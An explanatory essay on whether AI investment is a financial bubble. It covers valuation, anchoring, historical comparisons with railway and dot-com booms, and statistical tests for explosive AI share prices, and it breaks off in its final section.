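# Is AI a Financial Bubble, and Does Expecting Rapid Exponential Progress Distort Planning?

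## What a bubble is, what anchoring is, and how the two claims are linked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work people do by thinking, such as writing, programming or interpreting images. Investment in AI rose steeply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion for AI-related capital spending in 2026, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

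People often make two criticisms of the AI boom together. One is that AI is a financial bubble, like the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. The other is that governments and companies have settled on a single forecast of rapid exponential progress and plan badly because of it. The bubble claim is about what buyers paid for assets and the planning claim is about how people form expectations, so either could be true while the other is false. They are linked because the price of an AI company depends on how long its buyers expect fast growth to last.

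### What a company is worth

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash that a company pays out. Its fundamental value is what it is worth judged by that cash, discounted to today. Discounting allows for the fact that money next year is worth less than money now: an investor who can earn 10% a year elsewhere will pay no more than 100 today for a certain 110 in a year's time. If C₁ stands for next year's cash, C₂ for the cash of the year after, and r for the discount rate, then

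V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

and the sum runs on for as long as the asset pays. Barlevy (2025), in *Why Bubbles Occur*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, adopts this definition and concedes that working out the figure in practice is often close to impossible. His example is a house, whose value depends on rents that nobody can predict 50 years ahead.

Growth affects the valuation through the cash terms. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time is log 2 divided by log (1 + growth rate). At 50% a year, the quantity doubles in about 1.7 years and is 7.6 times as large after five years. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years.

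Suppose a firm pays 1 in cash this year, its payments grow 50% a year for n years and 3% a year forever after that, and investors discount at 10%. Someone who buys the firm today receives the payments from next year on, starting with 1.5. During the fast years, each payment's discounted value is 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36, times that of the one before, so later payments are worth more today than earlier ones. All the slow-year payments together are worth 1.03/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14.7, times the discounted value of the last fast-year payment. If n = 5, the fast years contribute about 14 and the slow years about 69, so the firm is worth about 83. If n = 3, they contribute about 6 and 37, and the firm is worth about 43.

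Ending fast growth two years early therefore removes nearly half the value, even though the two firms' accounts are identical for the first three years. An investor who pays 83 today is relying on a forecast of years four and five. For an AI company, that forecast depends largely on AI's trajectory, meaning how AI's capability, use or both change over time, so a belief about the trajectory is also a belief about the price.

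Uncertainty about growth can raise a firm's price as well as lower it. Suppose an investor thinks three and seven years of fast growth are equally likely. Seven years would make the firm worth about 158, so the average of the two cases is about 101, well above the 83 it is worth to an investor who is sure of five. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) describes the general result, from earlier work by Pástor and Veronesi, that uncertainty about growth can produce high valuations even when every investor is rational. If investors then learn that fast growth will last only three years, the price drops from 101 to 43, even though the buyer made no error. Raising the discount rate from 10% to 12% also lowers the value of the firm with five fast years, from 83 to 62, with no change in its business.

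### Bubbles, overbuilding and hype

In everyday speech, a bubble is a price that rose steeply and then collapsed, and the economic historian Charles Kindleberger defined it in much the same way. Barlevy explains why most economists want a different definition. Greenwood and colleagues found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's share prices rose more than 100% in two years, both outright and relative to the market. Prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years in 21 of those cases and kept rising in the other 19. A steep rise is therefore weak evidence that a price was too high, and even a crash may only mean that a later shock reduced demand.

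For the AI question, a suitable definition of a bubble is a period in which prices rise well above fundamental value because buyers expect further rises or hold unrealistic expectations of growth. Buyers with unrealistic expectations might pay 83 for a firm when the evidence supports only three years of fast growth. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) describes owners who hold an asset at more than its fundamental value because they believe they can resell it at a still higher price. Someone who buys for this reason needs no view on the future of AI. Economists write the price in this case as P = F + B, where F is fundamental value and B is the bubble part. B pays no cash, so the owner's only return on it is its growth, and in the standard model it must grow on average at the discount rate. If the discount rate is 10% and the bubble has a one-in-five chance of bursting each year, B must grow by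 a factor of 1.1/0.8, or 37.5%, in every year that it survives.

Such a bubble can form without anyone being fooled. Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2026), in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, model a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, spreads across many industries and prompts further inventions. Share prices in the model contain a bubble while the technology's benefits spread unevenly, even though all investors share the same beliefs and foresee the collapse. The knowledge that firms gained in the boom stays productive after the collapse. This theoretical result shows that a rational bubble can accompany a real technology, but not whether AI share prices contained one.

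Finding a bubble means estimating F, and people disagree about F in good faith. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Penn Today, his university's news service, that two investors can study the same company and reach very different values because the answer depends on the model and its assumptions. Wang and Chen, drawing on the economist Eugene Fama, add that anyone who judges a share overpriced is testing both the price and a valuation model, so the error may be in the model.

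Overbuilding means building more capacity than paying demand will use in time to earn back its cost. It concerns data centres and power lines more than share prices, and it can happen without a bubble, as when a company with fairly priced shares spends its own profits on capacity that customers turn out not to need. A bubble makes overbuilding more likely because, as Barlevy notes, a price above fundamental value encourages people to create assets that cost more than they are worth to society. Many owners of the telephone and internet networks of the late 1990s built too early to recover their costs, but the fibre served the internet of later decades. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) compares AI data centres with these networks, but notes that a data centre may stay useful after a crash while the processors inside it lose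 their expected value.

Hype, a looser term than either, means claims for a technology that go beyond the evidence. It can contribute to a bubble or encourage overbuilding. But a hyped company's shares can still be fairly priced, so an investor can learn little about its value from exaggerated claims alone.

### How users can gain while investors lose

A technology creates value for everyone who uses it, but shareholders own only the part that the firms selling it keep. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) explains how this value is divided. If an inventor cuts the cost of making a product from 100 to 60 and can keep 7% of the saving, the price settles at 62.8, and customers receive 37.2 of the 40 saved. Imitators then reduce the inventor's share each year.

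Nordhaus estimated this division from American profit margins and productivity between 1948 and 2001. He found that innovators initially keep about 7% of the gains, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year. Together these figures imply that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains, on top of a normal return on the money they had invested. He applied the estimate to the computer, software and communications companies of the late 1990s. To account for a $5.8 trillion rise in their market value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, he had to assume that they would keep 90% of the gains they created (a footnote says half). With a 7% share, the rise should have been about $410 billion.

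This is the clearest account of how an economy can change while its investors lose money, but the 2.2% should not be applied directly to AI. It is an average for the whole economy, the 20% came from patent data rather than the estimate itself, and Nordhaus observed that some industries, such as pharmaceuticals, keep far more. A chip maker with few rivals may too. A seller of AI software that competitors can copy within months is more like the firms he studied.

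Investors can also lose money by overestimating each competing firm's share of a large market. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, argue that big markets attract entrepreneurs and backers who are each overconfident of winning, and that together they overprice the whole field. If investors value ten firms as though each will hold a fifth of a market, they are counting on twice the sales the market will provide, even if they have forecast its size correctly.

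### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later estimates too close to a first number or story. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) named the effect and found it even when the first number came from a wheel of fortune.

An estimate is anchored if it depends on the starting point, so that the same person, given the same evidence but a different first number, would reach a different estimate. A forecaster with good reasons would reach much the same figure from either start, and would revise it when the evidence changed. A high forecast is therefore not in itself a sign of anchoring. A prediction of rapid AI progress that rests on years of measurement may prove wrong without being anchored. If someone settled on a prediction of slow progress when progress was slow and has barely changed it since, that prediction may be anchored. Whether a forecast proves right doesn't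 settle whether it was anchored, because a careless forecaster can be lucky.

Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain a planning error. People overestimate the chance that a series of steps will all succeed because they start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little. An investment in an AI company pays off only if AI keeps improving, customers use it, they pay enough for it, and the company keeps enough of what they pay. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed about 41% of the time. An investor who is rightly confident about AI progress, but carries that confidence over to profits, will pay too much. The planning claim could therefore help explain a bubble. It could also be true without one, since a ministry that misjudges the pace of AI may waste years of training budgets.

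### Fast or slow, justified or not

Whether progress is fast or slow, the evidence available to buyers may or may not support the prices they pay, as the earlier example of the firm illustrates.

| | Evidence supports the price | Price is above fundamental value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | AI improves quickly and sellers can keep enough of the gain. Buyers pay 83 on good evidence of five fast years. | AI improves quickly, but buyers overlook how soon rivals will cut prices. They pay 83 for a firm with three fast years ahead. |
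| Slow progress | AI improves slowly and buyers expect as much. They pay 43. | AI improves slowly, but buyers trust a story of rapid progress. They pay 83. |

Chip makers come closest to combining fast progress with a supportable price. In May 2026, Wang and Chen pointed to Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, which had $81.6 billion in revenue in one quarter. Sales on that scale support a high price but don't prove that any particular price is right. Wang and Chen saw much weaker support for the values of private companies that develop AI models and of application firms with thin profits, so different cells of the table may describe different parts of the industry at the same time.

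EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) names the two disappointing cases. In a "profitability bust", the technology works and the wider economy benefits, but the firms selling it cannot earn enough to repay the investment. With "dashed expectations", the gains arrive late or fall short, and investment and share prices drop together. The case of slow progress and fair prices gets the least attention, though it requires only that investors have modest expectations. Sales can also grow for years after AI's abilities level off, because many firms will still be learning to use what exists.

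Much of the argument about an AI bubble goes wrong because people confuse capability, diffusion and price. Capability is what AI systems can do, which researchers measure with tests. Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, governments and people, which surveys measure with a delay. Price is what investors pay, and it changes by the second. When a new model passes a harder test, that is evidence about capability, and it is relevant to price only through its effect on adoption, payment and profit.

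In December 2026, AI systems were improving very fast by the available measures, while AI shares stood well below their highs. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) put the Philadelphia index of chip shares more than 43% below its June record on 25 November. The index later climbed back above 10,000 points, then lost 6.4% the next day, 4 December (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). Derek Halpenny, an analyst at the bank MUFG, blamed higher interest rates and doubts about how companies were financing the expansion (The Irish Times 2026, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*). Higher rates reduce today's value of cash due far in the future, as in the example where it fell from 83 to 62, even if AI improves exactly as investors had expected.

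## How AI compares with earlier technology booms

Commentators often compare the AI boom to earlier railway booms. In WBUR's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026), a radio interview, the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed said the likeness to American railroad building in the 1870s made him nervous. *Technology Bubbles* (2025), by the economist Paul Krugman, describes the British Railway Mania of the 1840s for two paragraphs before naming it, and nearly every sentence in them could have been about AI. The University of Minnesota mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has worked out the Mania's finances in enough detail to test the comparison.

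### The Railway Mania

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, built by private companies with money from individual shareholders. Each new line needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Good harvests and low interest rates then set off a rush to invest in new lines. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, counts 91 miles of new line approved in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought shares. So did the Brontë sisters, after Emily had read everything about railways in the newspapers.

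The argument that investors paid too much for British railways in the 1840s rests on the gap between the revenue needed to justify their hopes and the revenue the railways took in. Odlyzko (2008) estimates in *Technology manias* that they invested about £200 million, or 40% of a year's national output. The whole industry's revenue from passengers and freight was £4.5 million in the year to June 1843 and £6.2 million in the year to June 1845. To justify investors' hopes, revenue needed to reach £30 million to £50 million by 1850, when the entire national budget was about £50 million. That required growth of 37% to 52% a year for five years, but revenue grew by about 15% a year, to £12.7 million.

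Odlyzko infers that target from the network investors were paying for and the profits they expected, since nobody wrote it down at the time. His longer study gives a higher figure of £60 million. These estimates are rough, but even £30 million is more than double the railways' revenue in 1850.

In Britain, professional forecasters called "traffic takers" projected railway revenue by counting the people and goods already moving by road and canal. Their estimates were very good in the 1830s but badly wrong in the 1840s. Edward Watkin, a railway manager, later described one who counted the sheep at a Wiltshire fair, assumed as many would travel every day of the year, doubled or trebled the total for growth, and concluded that sheep alone would earn the line 15%. The Railway Mania also had loud critics, led by The Times, but they mostly asked where the money for construction would come from,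 and hardly any asked whether enough people would ride the trains.

Investors in the 1840s railway boom remembered the boom of the 1830s, which was about half as large. It had also ended in a crash, but the lines then filled. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. When prices began to slide in 1845, many shareholders expected another recovery. They seem to have anchored on the 1830s, although there is no way to test this. People also talked of "railway speed" to mean that everything now moved faster, much as internet investors later talked of "Internet time". In both booms, the public adopted the technology more slowly than its backers assumed.

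Official projections put the return on railway capital at only about 7% a year, and three errors cut it to around 2.5%, less than the roughly 3% that government debt paid. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%, and revenue came in 30 to 40% short. An index of railway shares fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849, and Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of their £200 million. Charlotte Brontë's shares, issued at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20.

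The railways themselves stayed, and the network grew to 7,336 miles by 1852 and about 24,000 by the early 1920s, roughly the size enthusiasts in 1845 had expected by 1851. Some of the building was waste. Hackaday's *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (2026) blames the Mania for many of the duplicate and unprofitable lines that Britain closed in the 1960s. In Tim Harford's column *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, says Britain would have had a better network if it had planned centrally, as much of Europe did. Odlyzko (2016) thinks planners would probably have done worse, because so few people in the 1840s understood economic growth.

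Economists dispute whether the Railway Mania was a bubble in the strict sense. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, compared established railways with the 20 largest other companies in each of 417 weeks between 1843 and 1850. When he allowed only for current dividends and risk, railway shares looked overpriced for between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the method. They no longer looked overpriced when he also allowed for the dividend growth that followed. Dividends rose from 4.3% of paid-in capital in 1843 to 7.2% in 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. But investors in 1845 could not have known about that growth, and Campbell left out the companies founded during the boom. His result is compatible with overbuilding, since shares in existing lines may have been fairly priced while the country was paying for far too many new ones.

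### The dot-com share boom

Dot-com companies, which did business through websites, built little by comparison. Odlyzko puts their real investment at $10 billion to $20 billion, against about $150 billion for the American telecoms companies that were laying fibre in the same years. Their excess was mostly in share prices. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, stood at 1,005 on 9 August 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It had risen about fivefold by 10 March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018.

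In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch describe eToys, an online toy shop that the market valued at $7.7 billion in February 2000. That was 35% more than the chain Toys "R" Us, whose sales on one day in 1999 matched eToys' sales for the whole year. eToys closed in March 2001. Toys "R" Us went under in 2018 after losing its customers to general retailers such as Walmart and Amazon. Investors in eToys correctly predicted that shopping would move online, but they invested in the wrong company.

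Pets.com and the online grocer Webvan failed in the dot-com crash, while Amazon and eBay survived. Cisco, a profitable maker of network equipment, also survived, but its shares lost about 80% of their value. A supplier with real sales can survive a crash and still be a terrible investment for anyone who bought at the top.

### Scoring a technology for bubble risk

A researcher who studies only bubbles can find what they have in common, but not whether calm markets have the same features. The business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diet of winning racehorses and ignoring the losers. They searched newspapers and histories for four factors in 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, some with bubbles and some without. Together, the factors give a score from 0 to 8.

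One factor is uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the technology. Another is pure-play companies, which depend on that technology and whose shares investors can buy. The scholars also look for novice investors and for a narrative that leads many people to believe the same thing, often after a striking event. For example, 127 share offerings by aviation companies followed Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927.

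Goldfarb and Kirsch's best illustration compares investment in the same technology in Cleveland and London. Charles Brush's arc lamps lit a public square in Cleveland in 1879, and his company raised money from rich local acquaintances who meant to keep their shares. In London, the same lamps set off a bubble. The London exchange listed small companies and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford. In May 1882, the value of the Anglo-American Brush company dropped by £600,000 in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that the episode set back electric lighting in Britain for years.

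In October 2025 Goldfarb told Wired that AI scored 8 out of 8. But he and Kirsch scored the historical cases when they already knew which had crashed, and hindsight makes warning signs easy to find. They did settle on the framework before trying it on 30 more recent technologies, but that set included the internet, whose outcome everyone already knew. AI's score is a proper forecast because it came before the outcome, but it is only a single case.

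Goldfarb and Kirsch's argument is also partly circular. They call a boom and bust a bubble if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable narrative, but novices and narrative are also two of the four factors that are supposed to predict bubbles. Their evidence is more informative about which technologies have a boom and bust of any kind.

Scoring also takes judgement. Shares in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company rose from $50 to $600 within a year, and Goldfarb and Kirsch could not decide whether that was a bubble or a sensible response to an agreement by Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, not to compete. Giving AI full marks for pure plays in October 2025 was generous, since the public could not yet buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since listed, and by late November 2026 its shares had fallen below their offer price, according to *Off the Rails*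 (2026) in the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily. The listing makes the score of 8 easier to defend on that factor.

The choice of cases may matter most. A list of major innovations leaves out any technology that attracted a bubble and then failed. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* cites a 2018 study that found bubbles alongside 37 of 51 innovations from 1825 to 2000. At that rate, someone who predicted a bubble for every major innovation would be right 73% of the time without scoring any of them. A score of 8 adds information only if high-scoring technologies had bubbles clearly more than 73% of the time.

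### What decides the damage

In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner compare a bubble to a fire. A bubble needs assets that are easy to trade, plentiful money and credit, speculators who buy only to resell, and a spark. A technological spark occurs when companies using an invention earn unusual profits and their rising share prices attract buyers who know little about the business. A political spark occurs when a government pushes prices up, perhaps to spread home ownership or reduce its own debts.

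The Economist used this distinction in 2025 when it compared AI with ten past bubbles. It argues that politically driven bubbles do more harm because they push investors to move as a herd. Low interest rates and lenient property taxes inflated Japan's markets in the late 1980s. Its economy then stayed sluggish for decades, whereas no long slump followed the dot-com crash. The other three factors in the ranking are total capital spending, how long the assets last and who bears the losses. By what The Economist calls a rough-and-ready reckoning, an AI crash would do more damage than any of the ten except three nineteenth-century railway busts.

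The scores behind that ranking are mixed. Technology started the AI boom, although governments now encourage it. American AI firms had spent 3 to 4% of GDP over four years, against 15 to 20% for British railways in the 1840s, so the high ranking relies on forecasts of data-centre construction. Spending has since grown quickly, and Goldman Sachs estimates it at $765 billion for 2026. The historical figures are also uncertain. The Economist puts British railway investment at 13% of GDP in 1847, while Odlyzko's data give 7.3%.

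Losses do the most damage when they fall on banks, which then lend less. That happened after the British railway crash of the 1860s. Quinn told Harford that the collapse of the 1840s boom had limited effects because banks had stayed out of it, but The Economist notes that British unemployment doubled. American banks had financed little of the AI boom directly when The Economist published its article. Households were more exposed, with shares making up about 30% of their net worth, compared with 26% in early 2000. A fall in AI shares could reduce consumer spending even if no bank failed.

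### The telegraph and the electric light

Odlyzko doubts that railways and the internet are good guides to AI. The Economist's Schumpeter column *A history-lover's guide to the market panic over AI* (March 2025) gives his reason. Railway and telecoms companies knew early on that they would make money by taking business from older forms of transport and communication, but they misjudged how much business there was. With generative AI, he said, nobody yet knew the main uses or the source of the profits. He saw closer parallels in the American telegraph and electricity booms of the nineteenth century.

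Railway owners such as Cornelius Vanderbilt strung telegraph wires along their own tracks, much as large technology companies have added AI to their cloud services. Independent telegraph companies invested heavily and fought price wars, but profits came only after the Civil War, when commercial use soared. Western Union became enormously profitable until the telephone overtook it. Nvidia's position is closer to that of Brush, whose arc lamps took an early lead in electric lighting. Shares in Brush's British company soared as it sold licences to firms that Brush had helped to finance. Arc lighting was too expensive, and Thomas Edison's incandescent bulb replaced it. In both cases customers got what enthusiasts had promised, but the leading company lost its position to a newer technology.

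Part of Odlyzko's argument is now out of date. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in March 2026 that AI revenue was surging along with spending, which he considered rare in past booms and which made him less convinced that AI was a bubble. Customers are clearly willing to pay for AI, but telegraph companies also had paying customers, and price wars still kept their profits low for years.

Despite his doubt, Odlyzko and two other historians of technology and business all called AI a bubble in Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble*, and in November 2025 he told Harford that "we are losing contact with reality". He acknowledged that the large technology companies are rich enough to keep spending, whereas many earlier booms were supported by government money, though he said Britain's railways had almost none. But if demand disappointed, those companies could cut their orders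 from Nvidia and sell surplus chips second-hand, and Nvidia's share price could then collapse.

### A statistical comparison with the dot-com era

Few researchers have tried to measure the resemblance between booms. In *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) asked whether scientists' publishing habits before the dot-com crash could serve as a warning for AI. They began with influential papers, such as the first descriptions of the World Wide Web and the 2017 paper behind modern language models, and collected the papers that cited them, then the papers that cited those. For each year they mapped which authors cited which, and measured how closely connected the network was and how often its members worked together. They combined these measures with monthly share indices and data on new listings, and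 used machine-learning models to look for the 1994–2001 pattern in 2017–2024.

The dot-com pattern did not recur with AI, although one group of AI scientists resembled their dot-com predecessors. Chelikavada and Bennett concluded that AI was either a new kind of bubble or no bubble at all, which does not settle the question. They had only one earlier bubble to learn from, so they could not separate features typical of bubbles from those peculiar to the 1990s. Their database also returned at most 200 citing papers for each paper. They thought this hardly mattered because few papers are cited that often, but a boom's founding papers are the most likely to exceed the limit. The data end in 2024, before the heaviest spending and the falls of 2026.

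### Where the likeness holds

The table compares AI with the two booms that commentators mention most often. The middle column includes telecoms companies because they built the networks that the dot-coms used.

| | British railways, 1840s | Dot-coms and telecoms, late 1990s | AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits of the builders | Campbell found that established lines paid dividends throughout, though these more than halved after 1847. | Goldfarb and Kirsch note that few dot-coms had made a profit. | The largest builders are very profitable. Many younger AI companies are not. |
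| Debt | Mostly share capital from individuals, with some borrowing at high rates. | Dot-coms sold shares; telecoms companies borrowed heavily. | The Economist expected big technology firms' own cash to cover about half of data-centre spending, with insurers, pension funds and private lenders among the other funders. |
| Use of capacity | Revenue rose every year, but Odlyzko's figures show it falling from £2,499 a mile in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848. | Far more long-distance fibre than the internet then needed. | Thompson reports fast-growing revenue. Demand for data centres still under construction is unknown. |
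| Lifetime of assets | Trains still run on some of the main lines. | About 15 years for telecoms assets, by The Economist's estimate. | About nine years for the average American technology firm, and less for leading chips. |

The companies building AI are in better financial shape than most of those in earlier technology booms, but their assets wear out faster. A railway built ten years too early was still usable when passengers came, whereas a data centre left idle for five years would need new chips.

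Past booms can disprove general claims. The railways of the 1840s show that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money, and those of the 1830s show that wild speculation is sometimes profitable. But we can't use past booms to estimate the odds that AI is a bubble, because commentators choose their examples knowing how each one ended. We also can't use them to predict when a crash will come. Critics were warning about railways in 1844, and prices kept rising until the summer of 1845. The most useful part of the railway history for judging AI is Odlyzko's comparison of the revenue investors needed with the revenue customers could provide. The same comparison for AI has to start from what investors have paid and what the companies earn.

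## What AI share prices show

Economists can look for a bubble in a share price without first estimating what the share is worth. Their method relies on the fact that the bubble part of a price must keep growing at the discount rate, so it must add more each year as it gets larger. In the simplest models, fundamental value rises at a steady pace, apart from changes caused by news. Statisticians call a price explosive if it accelerates more than a steady rise and news would normally explain.

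### Testing for an explosive price

The test begins with a regression, which finds the line that best predicts today's price from yesterday's:

xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here xₜ is today's price, μ is a constant and uₜ is the part that yesterday's price could not predict. Researchers usually add a few recent price changes to the equation to capture short-run patterns. The key number is δ. If δ is below 1, a high price tends to fall back towards its average. If δ equals 1, the price is a random walk, which means it changes by μ a day on average and the rest of the change comes from news. If δ is above 1, the expected rise gets larger as the price gets higher. With δ at 1.02 and μ at zero, a price of 100 is expected to rise by 2 and a price of 200 by 4.

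Any share that gains a steady 10% a year has a δ slightly above 1 when the price is in dollars, so researchers often use the logarithm of the price instead. Steady percentage growth then counts as ordinary drift, and δ exceeds 1 only if the percentage gains get larger.

Even a random walk will sometimes produce an estimated δ above 1 by chance. Researchers therefore divide the excess over 1 by its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is, and compare the result with those from many simulated random walks. If fewer than 5% of the simulations produce a larger figure, they call the price explosive at the 5% level.

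In 2011 the econometricians Phillips, Wu and Yu turned this into a way of dating bubbles. They run the regression on an early stretch of the data, then rerun it after adding each later observation. The explosive period starts when the test statistic first rises above its critical value and ends when it drops back below. But every sample starts on the same date, so an early boom and crash remains in all the later ones. This makes the price look as if it returns to its average, which can hide a second bubble. In 2015 Phillips, Shi and Yu addressed the problem by trying every possible start date for each end date, subject to a minimum length, and keeping the largest statistic. Central banks now use their version to monitor markets.

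Two papers from 2026 disagree about AI shares largely because they correct the standard test for different faults. Neither procedure can identify why a price accelerated.

### Explosive periods in AI shares

The standard test assumes that volatility is constant. AI shares break that assumption because they swing far more around earnings reports than in quiet months, and a burst of large swings can push the test statistic above its critical value. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, measured volatility over each window and simulated their critical values with volatility that changes over time. They also set a separate critical value for the end of a bubble. To screen out brief spikes, they required a share's test statistic to stay above the starting value for two months and below the ending value for one month.

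Sarkar and Wells tested the daily prices of 12 large technology and chip companies. The older procedure found explosive prices in 11 of the 12 for 2022 to 2026, and in 10 of the 11 it could test for 2018 to 2020. Sarkar and Wells thought it implausible that nearly all these shares were in a bubble nearly all the time. Their own version found explosive prices only in Tesla in the earlier period and in six companies in the later one: Nvidia, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Broadcom, the software company Palantir, the memory-chip maker Micron, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips. At the 10% level they used, chance alone would produce about one false alarm among 12 companies. Six is well above that, but chip shares rise and fall together, so the six results are not independent.

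Nvidia's episode ran from January to August 2024 in most of the paper, and from November 2023 to September 2024 in its main results. Sarkar and Wells were encouraged that it began after an earnings surprise. But better earnings also raise fundamental value, so the price would be expected to jump on good results even without a bubble. The end date marks when the price stopped accelerating, rather than a crash. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, after the supposed collapse.

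Three episodes were still running when the data ended in early 2026. TSMC's began in September 2025, and Alphabet's and Micron's in October. Micron was the clearest case, because it was the only company whose whole 95% range of estimates for δ was above 1. For most of the others the range included 1, so an ordinary random walk remained possible.

### False alarms from a real technology

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, found a more basic fault. They modelled a technology that really does raise dividends: growth speeds up as firms adopt it, peaks, and returns to normal. If gₜ is the extra growth in period t, the logarithm of the price divided by the dividend equals a constant plus

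Tₜ = gₜ₊₁ + ρgₜ₊₂ + ρ²gₜ₊₃ + …

where ρ, about 0.97 a year for American shares, makes distant gains count for less. Before the extra growth starts, T rises by a factor of 1/ρ each year simply because the gains are getting closer. A rational bubble has to grow at exactly that rate. Once adoption begins, T can go on accelerating for a while, and it then falls as less of the boom remains to look forward to. On a chart this looks like a bubble and a crash, yet nobody in the model has paid more than fundamental value.

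Chen and colleagues simulated markets of this kind without bubbles, using figures that resemble post-war American shares. The Phillips, Shi and Yu test, set to give false alarms 5% of the time, gave them 93% of the time when applied to prices and 100% of the time when applied to the price-dividend ratio. A smaller technology shock than the one Chen and colleagues assumed would cause fewer false alarms. When they first subtracted the technology's true contribution, the false alarm rate returned to normal.

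In real data nobody knows the true contribution, so they estimated it. They chose a period they assumed was free of bubbles and measured how the Nasdaq Composite, after inflation, had moved with patents, productivity and investment in information technology (IT). They then used that relationship to predict the index in later years and tested the gap between the actual and predicted values.

For the dot-com years, with 1975 to 1990 as the bubble-free period, the unadjusted test found explosive Nasdaq prices in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, only December 1999 to March 2000 remained. That result is fragile because it only just passes the 10% level and disappears if the bubble-free period ends in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990. Sarkar and Wells, working on the same index, also found that prices became explosive before the crash, but they put the start in April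 1995, more than four years before the adjusted test did.

Chen and colleagues found no explosive behavior from 2020 to 2025, using 2006 to 2019 as the bubble-free period. The test statistic was −0.275, below the 1.810 needed for significance even at the 10% level, and the result held for all 121 bubble-free periods they tried. However, one version with nine explanatory variables was significant at the 10% level.

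But the unadjusted test found no explosive period in the AI years either, so the adjustment did not produce this result. Sarkar and Wells also found none in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2026. The two papers therefore agree about the index, and in the AI era the false alarms that Chen and colleagues warn of arise only for individual companies.

Chen and colleagues' result for the AI years also limits how large a bubble could be, but doesn't rule one out. Suppose a bubble adds 30% to share prices, and companies use the easier funding to buy more computing equipment. The procedure counts that equipment as evidence of higher fundamental value. If the extra spending raises the predicted index by 20%, a gap of only about 10% is left to test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When the test finds explosive prices, the true bubble is probably larger than the gap, and when it finds none,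 spending that the bubble encouraged may have hidden it.

This weakness is more serious for AI than for the dot-coms. A 10% rise in IT investment lifts the predicted index by about 23% in the regression for 2006 to 2019, compared with about 4% in the regression behind the dot-com result. The AI boom has consisted largely of IT investment, and people disagree about whether that investment will pay off. From 2020 to 2025, the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the level the procedure predicted. Investors may have been cautious, or the formula may have given too much weight to spending on data centres.

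The two papers differ most on individual companies. Chen and colleagues tested seven of them, using each firm's revenue and research spending per share to predict its share price.

| | Sarkar and Wells, allowing for volatility | Chen and colleagues, standard test | Chen and colleagues, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq since 2020 | Not explosive | Not explosive | Not explosive |
| Nvidia | Explosive until 2024 | Explosive | Not explosive |
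| Alphabet | Explosive from October 2025 | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Microsoft | Not explosive | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Tesla | Explosive, June 2020 to March 2021 | Explosive, mostly 2020–21 | Explosive |
| Apple | Not explosive | Not explosive | Explosive |

Tesla is the only company that both papers still flag after their corrections, and its episode came before the generative AI boom. Apple is a doubtful case because the formula explained only 41% of the past variation in its price, compared with at least 74% for the companies that the adjustment cleared. A poor prediction leaves a large gap between the predicted and actual price, so the test may be detecting the formula's error rather than a bubble.

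Both data sets end before June 2026, so neither covers the steepest part of the rise in chip shares.

### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

A simpler approach is to count how often earlier steep rises ended in a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) did this to test Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. It divided American shares into 48 industries and counted a doubling only if the industry had also gained at least 50% over five years, which left out recoveries from a slump. This produced the 40 cases mentioned earlier, 21 of which ended in a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40% within two years.

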